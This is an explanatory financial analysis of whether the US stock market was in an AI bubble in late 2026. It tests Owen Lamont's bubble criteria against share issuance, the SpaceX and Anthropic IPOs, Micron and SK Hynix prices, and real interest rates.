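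AI stocks fell again on 22 October, and the S&P 500 had its worst day since July, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026). Alphabet, one of the companies paying for the AI boom, lost more than 12% on 29 October, its worst day ever, after it told investors that AI was making it burn through cash faster. Intel fell 28.6% on 30 October after a disappointing profit forecast, its worst day since 1974. Amazon, which is also paying for the boom, had used up $42.4 billion more cash in twelve months than its business brought in. Associated Press' *Why Wall Street tumbled to its worst day since June* (2026) quotes a fund manager, Joe Tigay, who thought the AI trade was leaving its "hopes and dreams phase".

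Even so, the S&P 500 ended October only 3.1% below its record, and nearly as many of its stocks rose as fell on the worst day. The index fell mainly because its largest companies did, whereas in a panic nearly all stocks fall together. Nvidia's 4.2% loss pulled the index down more than Intel's 28.6% loss because Nvidia has a much greater weight in it. The season that Lamont considers most dangerous ended without a disaster, and two weeks later the S&P 500 had its best week since August, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Street notches winning week after series of turbulent days* (2026).

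The rise before October had been just as uneven. In mid-October the index was up about 12% for the year, but its median stock had gained only about 6% and about 185 stocks had fallen.

Many of the largest moves since July followed company news, which favours Lamont's rational explanation. Microsoft rose on evidence of profits, and Alphabet and Intel fell after their results. SK Hynix's two prices favour the other explanation. Share prices also lost some support when the ten-year Treasury yield passed 5.30% in October. In January, Lamont had cited low bond yields as one reason to doubt that stocks were clearly overvalued.

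### Did the gains of May last?

In his June note for Acadian Asset Management, Lamont wrote that the extreme moves of spring should reverse if they came from speculation and continue if they reflected real changes in companies' prospects. A rough starting point for testing this is late May, when Micron and SK Hynix both passed $1 trillion in market value. For Micron, that is about $884 a share, based on Ehsan's figures for its share price and market value in November.

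| Date in 2026 | Micron's share price | Compared with $884 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 June | $1,213.56 | +37% |
| 29 July | $739.00 | −16% |
| 28 October | $983.23 | +11% |
| 4 November | $795.23 | −10% |
| Late November | $629.79 | −29% |
| Early December | $731.53 | −17% |

*Micron Just Gained 16% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026) gives the last two prices. By this calculation, Micron traded at about $471 at the start of May. By early December it had lost a little over a third of its May gain, or more if its market value was well above $1 trillion at the end of May. The S&P 500 had moved by only a few percent, so measuring Micron against the market would not change the result much.

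SK Hynix's value has to be estimated less directly. According to 方, Trium valued the whole gap between the Seoul and New York prices at up to $8 billion in November. If $42 per ADR adds up to $8 billion, and the ADRs are 2.5% of the company, SK Hynix was worth roughly $690 billion at the Seoul price. That is about 30% less than in late May, so it had lost most of its May gain. At the New York price, it was still worth about $1 trillion and had kept the whole gain. Lamont's May figures use the Korean shares, so the Seoul price is the right one for his test, but the result depends on a gap that he himself calls crazy.

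The May gains therefore partly reversed, SK Hynix's more than Micron's. The result depends heavily on the date chosen, since the test would have shown the moves continuing at the end of June and, for Micron, on 28 October as well.

Micron's share price fell because investors were paying less for each dollar of profit, not because its business had shrunk. Quarterly revenue rose from $41.5 billion in the results published in June to $54.2 billion in those published in September, and the company expected about $61.5 billion for the following quarter. In early November the shares cost about five times the earnings analysts expected, although UBS had argued in May that investors would start to value Micron more like a normal company.

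A low multiple can mean that a stock is cheap or that investors expect the company's profits to fall soon. Ehsan points out that memory stocks often look cheapest when earnings are near their peak, and he worries that makers of phones and computers will use less memory if it stays so expensive. Micron has contracts for more than 75% of the chips it expects to ship in fiscal 2027, but about a quarter of the revenue from those contracts moves with market prices. Chinese manufacturers are also gaining market share.

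Micron's chief executive said on 1 December that the shortage would last into 2028. Analysts' average price target was $1,503, about twice the share price. Pessimists were talking about a fall to $500, which would erase nearly all of May's gain.

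## November 2026: a 70% chance of an AI bubble

In November 2026 Lamont took back the headline of his January article. "Today, I would no longer write those words," he wrote in *The smart money is selling equity*, a note for Acadian Asset Management. He told Fortune by email that there was a 70% chance the US stock market was already in an AI bubble. Lichtenberg published the estimate on 18 November, the evening before Anthropic shares began trading.

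Companies' share sales had changed his mind. In January, share issuance was the only test he answered with a firm no. By his November count, US companies had sold $2.4 trillion more stock than they bought back in the twelve months to 12 November, or 3.1% of the market's value. They had bought back a net $69 billion in the year to November 2025 and $397 billion in the year before that. "I think we basically have all four horsemen now," he said, though Fortune's headline left out "basically".

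Lamont was still cautious about the two tests he trusts most, which fits an estimate of 70% better than certainty. He told Lichtenberg that the market might be overvalued but was "not absurdly overvalued", and that net issuance was positive but "not strongly positive".

Lichtenberg also set the net $2.4 trillion beside January's figure of roughly $1 trillion in gross buybacks, which exaggerates the change.

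### SpaceX at full market value

SpaceX accounts for $2.2 trillion of the $2.4 trillion. Lamont's formula counts a newly listed company at its full market value, but SpaceX sold less than 5% of its shares in the IPO and raised $86 billion.

The result depends almost entirely on this choice:

| How one counts SpaceX | SpaceX adds | Total net issuance | Share of market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At full market value, as Lamont does | $2.2 trillion | $2.4 trillion | 3.1% |
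| At the cash it raised | $86 billion | $278 billion | 0.36% |
| Not at all | $0 | $192 billion | 0.25% |

The percentages use a market worth about $77 trillion, which is what Lamont's own figures imply.

The $2.2 trillion also reflects June's prices, at about $167 a share. By early August the shares cost only a little over $100. The formula treats the fall as a bad return for investors, so SpaceX's contribution stays the same for twelve months however far its shares fall.

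Lamont has good reason to count a company's whole value, rather than only the cash it raised, when he compares 2026 with earlier bubbles, because he counted the IPOs of 1999 and 2021 the same way. On that basis, SpaceX alone added about 2.8% of the market's value, nearly as much as all the companies that listed in 2021.

Full market value is a much worse measure of what the smart money thinks, because it counts the whole company even when the owners keep more than 95% of it. Lamont called the question of SpaceX "tough". He told Lichtenberg that one company was not enough to make a wave of issuance, but that waves might also be concentrated in a market where a handful of companies are so large. He had been stricter in January, when he wrote that a listing by just one of the three private giants would not count. The figure for November is 0.25% under that rule.

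A reading of 0.25% is unusual for the past two decades but not over a longer period. Lamont wrote in January that net issuance was positive for much of the 1990s, including several years when he sees no bubble.

### The Magnificent Seven and everyone else

The largest technology companies more than account for the $192 billion that remains. Lamont found that the Magnificent Seven bought back a net $144 billion of stock in the year to November 2024 and had since become net sellers of $276 billion. If that figure covers the same twelve months as his total, subtraction gives the figure for all other companies:

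| Net issuance | Year to November 2024 | Year to 12 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Magnificent Seven | −$144 billion | +$276 billion |
| SpaceX | Not listed | +$2.2 trillion |
| All other companies | −$253 billion | −$84 billion |
| Total | −$397 billion | +$2.4 trillion |

Companies other than SpaceX and the seven giants were therefore still buying back more stock than they sold, even counting every other IPO at full market value. In 1999, by contrast, hundreds of new companies sold shares. But the companies outside this group of eight had also moved in the direction Lamont describes, with net buybacks only a third as large as two years earlier.

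### Two figures that do not match January's

Lamont's November figures don't match his January figures for the same periods. In January he wrote that companies bought about $500 billion more stock a year than they sold, or 0.9% of the market's value. In November he gave $69 billion for the year to November 2025, or about 0.1%. In January he put the 2021 peak above 2%. His November figure of 3.1% for 2026 is supposed to be below that peak, so the peak must be above 3.1% in the new figures.

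Both figures rose by similar amounts. If the new series is about 0.8 percentage points higher throughout, −0.9% becomes −0.1%, and a 2021 peak of, say, 2.4% becomes 3.2%. A correction to the 2025 data alone could not explain the change for 2021, so Lamont probably changed his method or his set of companies. He may have added foreign companies listed in New York or stopped subtracting some cash takeovers. His January chart used monthly data from CRSP, a research centre that supplies stock prices to academics, while the new count ends mid-month, which also suggests a different source.

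If this guess is right, the new verdict is less secure than it looks. On January's basis, net issuance in November 2026 would be about 2.3%. Without SpaceX it would be roughly −0.5%, so companies would still be net buyers of shares. The new basis also weakens the January article's "firm no", because it implies that companies bought back only 0.1% of the market over the year.

As a separate check, Federal Reserve figures show net share issuance of $205.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $612.8 billion in the second, according to The News International's *Anthropic and SpaceX IPOs flood US stock market with new supply* (2026). These are probably annual rates, since *Net Equity Supply Turns Positive* describes the preceding figure, −$216 billion, as an annualized pace. Dividing by four gives net issuance of about $51 billion in the first quarter and $153 billion in the second.

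SpaceX's $86 billion is more than half of the second-quarter figure. Without it, net sales would still have been about $67 billion, and they were also positive in the first quarter, before SpaceX went public. The Federal Reserve's data therefore support Lamont's claim that companies went from buying to selling. They also suggest that the change was small until SpaceX's offering.

### Overpriced shares or data centres

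In his note, Lamont gives two possible reasons for the sales. Either "the smart money is selling because the market is overpriced", or companies "need to fund the AI buildout". When Lichtenberg asked him which he favoured, Lamont answered, "I'm not sure. Could be both."

Meta, Alphabet and Oracle are building data centres on an enormous scale, and they need money to do it. Meta announced plans to raise nearly $98 billion of equity to pay for its AI spending. Alphabet was planning in June to sell up to $85 billion of shares, according to 董 in *超级IPO、超级增发不断！天量融资之下，美股“核心亮点之一”已经没了*. TD Securities strategists noted that Oracle had also issued stock.

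The order in which companies used different sources of money also suggests that they needed it. Vincent Deluard of the brokerage StoneX said they had first spent their profits, then borrowed, and were now using cash flow, debt and equity all at once. A company that mainly wanted to take advantage of an absurd share price would have sold shares before using up the alternatives.

High share prices may help explain why companies that needed cash sold stock instead of more bonds. In June the S&P 500 cost about 25 times its companies' annual profits, so buyers of $100 of a typical company's new stock got a claim on about $4 of current profit a year. By October the ten-year Treasury yield had passed 5.3%, and companies pay more than the government to borrow, so $100 of new debt would have cost at least $5.30 a year in interest. The comparison is crude, because profits may grow and interest is tax-deductible.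 John Luke Tyner of Aptus Capital Advisors thought that the companies raising money were probably not doing so because they considered their stock cheap, 董 reported.

Companies with large AI bills sold stock while other companies bought back their own. One would expect this if the sellers were raising money for data centres, but also if only AI stocks were overpriced. Stock sales by a very profitable chip maker with no need for outside money would be better evidence of overpricing.

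The motive may matter less for an investor than for Lamont's diagnosis, because Baker and Wurgler, after accounting for investment, still found in their data that low returns followed when companies favored issuing stock over debt.

### What a higher real interest rate does

Lamont also thought the case for overvaluation had become stronger, because long-term real (after-inflation) interest rates had risen by about one percentage point during the year. Each one-point rise in real interest rates takes one point off the excess CAPE yield, which measures how much more stocks offer than bonds.

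In early January the excess was 1.7%, with CAPE at 39 and a real bond yield of 0.9%. The calculation after the rise, with CAPE unchanged, is:

1 ÷ 39 − 1.9% = 0.7%

CAPE probably changed little between late January and early December. The S&P 500 rose only about 6%, and the ten-year average of profits also grew as strong recent results replaced those of 2016.

Stock prices would have to fall by 28% to make up for that one percentage point. The CAPE would then be 28, and stocks would earn about 3.6% of their price, which would restore the excess of 1.7%.

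The result looks worse with Farran's preferred measure, the yield on inflation-protected Treasury bonds. The excess yield on that measure was 0.6% in January, and a one-point rise in the real yield would lower it to −0.4%. Stocks would then offer less than bonds, as they did in the dot-com bubble, though the excess yield would still be higher than in late 1999, when the same calculation gives roughly −1.6%.

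This change does not depend on SpaceX or on how one counts an IPO. If the ratio of prices to expected profits stays the same, it lowers the equity premium Lamont gave in January, from 1.6–2.6% to 0.6–1.6%. His main defence of January's prices had become much weaker, although he still did not consider overvaluation a "slam dunk".

### Anthropic goes public

Lamont told Lichtenberg that his 70% would become a definite yes if, among other things, Anthropic's IPO went ahead and succeeded, and a wave of smaller IPOs followed, like the one in 2021. He put such a wave at hundreds of IPOs, or about five a week.

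The first of these happened within days. Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion of its shares at $83 each, for $93.5 billion, and that trading had begun on 19 November. The company sold another $26 billion of stock privately at the same price. The IPO broke the record SpaceX had set five months earlier.

How successful Anthropic's IPO looked depended on the day. The shares closed at just over $97 on their debut, 17% above the offer price, while US indices were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The following week they fell as low as $73.85. They then closed at $106.45 on 30 November after gaining about 16% in a day (AiSeek, 2026, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*).

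Anthropic's shares rose another 8.3% on 3 December and closed at a record (每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026)). The next morning they touched $124.17, then fell to $114.44 by 9:47, 5.45% below the previous close (每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026)). The record close was therefore about $121, or 46% above the offer price. Anthropic was also about to join the Nasdaq 100, which would require funds that track the index to buy its shares, and *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) suggested that this could push the price higher.

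By early December most investors would have called the IPO a success, and Lamont's first condition appears to have been met. But the shares had risen from 24% below their first closing price to a record high in little more than a week. Such a quick recovery in so large a company is an example of the wild swings Lamont described in June.

Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* that Anthropic was worth $1.6 trillion at the end of its first week. Adding that to Lamont's total, with everything else unchanged, brings net issuance to $4 trillion, or about 5.1% of the enlarged market. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because his formula uses the month-end price and Anthropic's shares rose in the last week of November. Lamont had put the 2000 peak at more than 5%.

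Counting only the money that SpaceX and Anthropic received reduces the total to about $396 billion, or 0.5% of the market. By December, Lamont's data could support either the claim that issuance had reached its dot-com peak or the claim that it was a tenth of that level. The first comparison at least treats both periods the same way.

The terms of the sale support the explanation that companies needed cash. Existing shareholders sold only about 2% of the shares in the IPO, for roughly $2 billion, and the rest of the money went to Anthropic. If the people who knew the company best thought $83 was far too high, few acted on it, though large shareholders often have to wait several months after a listing to sell.

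AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC, all suppliers to Anthropic, bought the $26 billion of shares that it sold privately. Their purchases are weak evidence of whether the price was right, because a well-funded Anthropic can order more chips and computing power from them. Lamont had argued in 2025 that outsiders can learn little about prices from such circular deals unless the deals lead to sales of stock to the public. Anthropic's private sale took place at the same time as a public sale more than three times as large.

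It is also not obvious that the shares were overpriced. In the autumn Anthropic was reportedly aiming for a valuation of nearly $2 trillion, about what it was worth by 3 December. Evalueserve's *Anthropic and the Mega-IPO March Set to Rewire Capital Flows* estimated that this valuation would require annualized revenue to grow from about $65 billion to between $190 billion and $200 billion by 2028. Very few companies of that size have grown so fast, but investors in SpaceX had paid more per dollar of revenue.

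### The wave of smaller IPOs

Lamont's own figures show that his second condition had not been met by mid-November. The companies that listed in 2021 were worth about 3% of the market. The same share in 2026 would be about $2.3 trillion, not counting SpaceX. But all companies other than SpaceX and the Magnificent Seven had together reduced the supply of stock by $84 billion, so new listings could not have reached that size unless buybacks had also surged.

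It is less certain whether the number of IPOs meets Lamont's threshold. 董 reported that about 160 companies had announced IPOs by the middle of June, almost seven a week. That rate would meet the threshold, but the count is probably broader than Lamont's, since his count for all of 2025 was only 90. The 160 companies planned to raise a little over $120 billion, and SpaceX's initial $75 billion was more than 60% of it. The others would have raised less than $300 million each on average.

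2026 looked unlike 2021, when many small and dubious companies listed. In June, Jim Bianco of Bianco Research said investors had an unlimited appetite for AI, while companies outside it were mostly standing still. If a few giant companies can take most of the money, a bubble might never produce the hundreds of small IPOs that Lamont is waiting for.

### Fund managers sell technology stocks

Professional investors were also cutting back on technology stocks. In Bank of America's November survey, the net percentage of fund managers with more technology stock than their benchmark fell from 37% to 12%. Lichtenberg reported that this was the largest one-month drop since June 2006. The figure had been 26% in June, so managers had added to their technology holdings over the summer and early autumn.

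The survey does not fit Lamont's test of bubble beliefs well, because fund managers who are selling technology stocks no longer seem to expect those stocks to keep rising. Their selling also does not show what they thought of the whole market, since a manager can move from technology into other stocks.

With both companies and fund managers selling, other investors had to be buying, most likely individuals. In June, individuals accounted for about a fifth of US trading volume, twice their share in 2010, and SpaceX reserved up to 20% of its IPO for them, more than is usual. This is only indirect evidence for Lamont's test of inflows, because existing small investors can trade more without any newcomers entering the market.

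### January's five signs in December

None of the five signs of a full-blown bubble that Lamont listed in January had fully appeared by early December 2026:

| Sign | Early December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least one IPO every business day, many of them doubling on the first day | Perhaps often enough on a broad count, but SpaceX gained 19% and Anthropic 17% | Not met |
| SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic all go public | SpaceX and Anthropic have listed | Two of three |
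| Magnificent Seven issue $1 trillion of new equity | $276 billion after subtracting buybacks | About a quarter |
| Nasdaq 100 doubles in a year | About 27,300, compared with about 25,000 at the start of 2026 | Not met |
| CAPE rises to 80 | Still near 40 | Not met |

OpenAI may not go public until 2027, according to ABN AMRO's *The coming AI IPO wave*. The Magnificent Seven's gross sales must have exceeded $276 billion, and Meta's plans alone could add a lot, but the total was still far below $1 trillion.

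Price-related signs of a bubble had, if anything, become less likely. The Nasdaq 100 fell by about 12% between early October and early December, based on index levels in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) and *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026). The S&P 500 lost about 5% over the same period. Lamont's definition of a bubble requires a self-sustaining rise in prices, but he raised his estimate to 70% while prices were falling.

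The number of signs had changed little since January, but the wave of new listings was historic in dollar value and had already exceeded what he imagined. Even without OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic brought stock worth about $3.8 trillion to the market, compared with $3 trillion for all three companies in his January scenario.

### Other views of the share sales

The Irish Times changed its view along with Lamont. In December 2025 it used his research to argue that an Anthropic IPO at $350 billion would not make a bubble. Anthropic's value had more than quadrupled by the time the newspaper published *Anthropic’s IPO adds to warning signs of an AI bubble* (2026), which treated the surge in new shares as a possible sign that the market was overpriced.

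Grantham's firm GMO estimated that further share sales could push down US stocks and warned of a potential 20% fall, according to International Business Times' *Could SpaceX And Anthropic's Record IPOs Undermine A Key Pillar* (2026). If investors have to absorb more stock, prices may fall even when the sellers have no opinion about its value, so this argument does not require companies to be smart money.

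The day after SpaceX's debut, *The hottest debate on Wall Street right now* (Ma, 2026) quoted a more optimistic view of heavy issuance, that companies tend to sell stock when investors want it, profits are growing and appetite for risk is high. Share sales would then be a feature of good times and not necessarily a warning. Lamont could accept this and still worry, because the same conditions existed in early 2000.

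Evidence on large IPOs falls between these views. Noah Weisberger of BCA Research reportedly studied about 12,000 IPOs over 40 years. In the twelve months after the large ones, the S&P 500 usually did worse than at other times, with a median gain of 8%, but it still rose in about 80% of cases. That is a reason to expect somewhat lower returns after the SpaceX and Anthropic IPOs.

Economists at London Business School and the University of Cambridge analysed 170 years of financial journalism and put the chance that AI stocks were in a bubble in September 2026 as high as 97%, according to *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026). That figure is the top of a range across several statistical methods. It applies to AI stocks, while Lamont's 70% is for the whole US market, so both could be right.

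On 10 October, users of the betting site Polymarket gave a 6% chance that the AI bubble would burst by the end of the year. Lamont's estimate does not contradict theirs, because he was not predicting when prices would fall.
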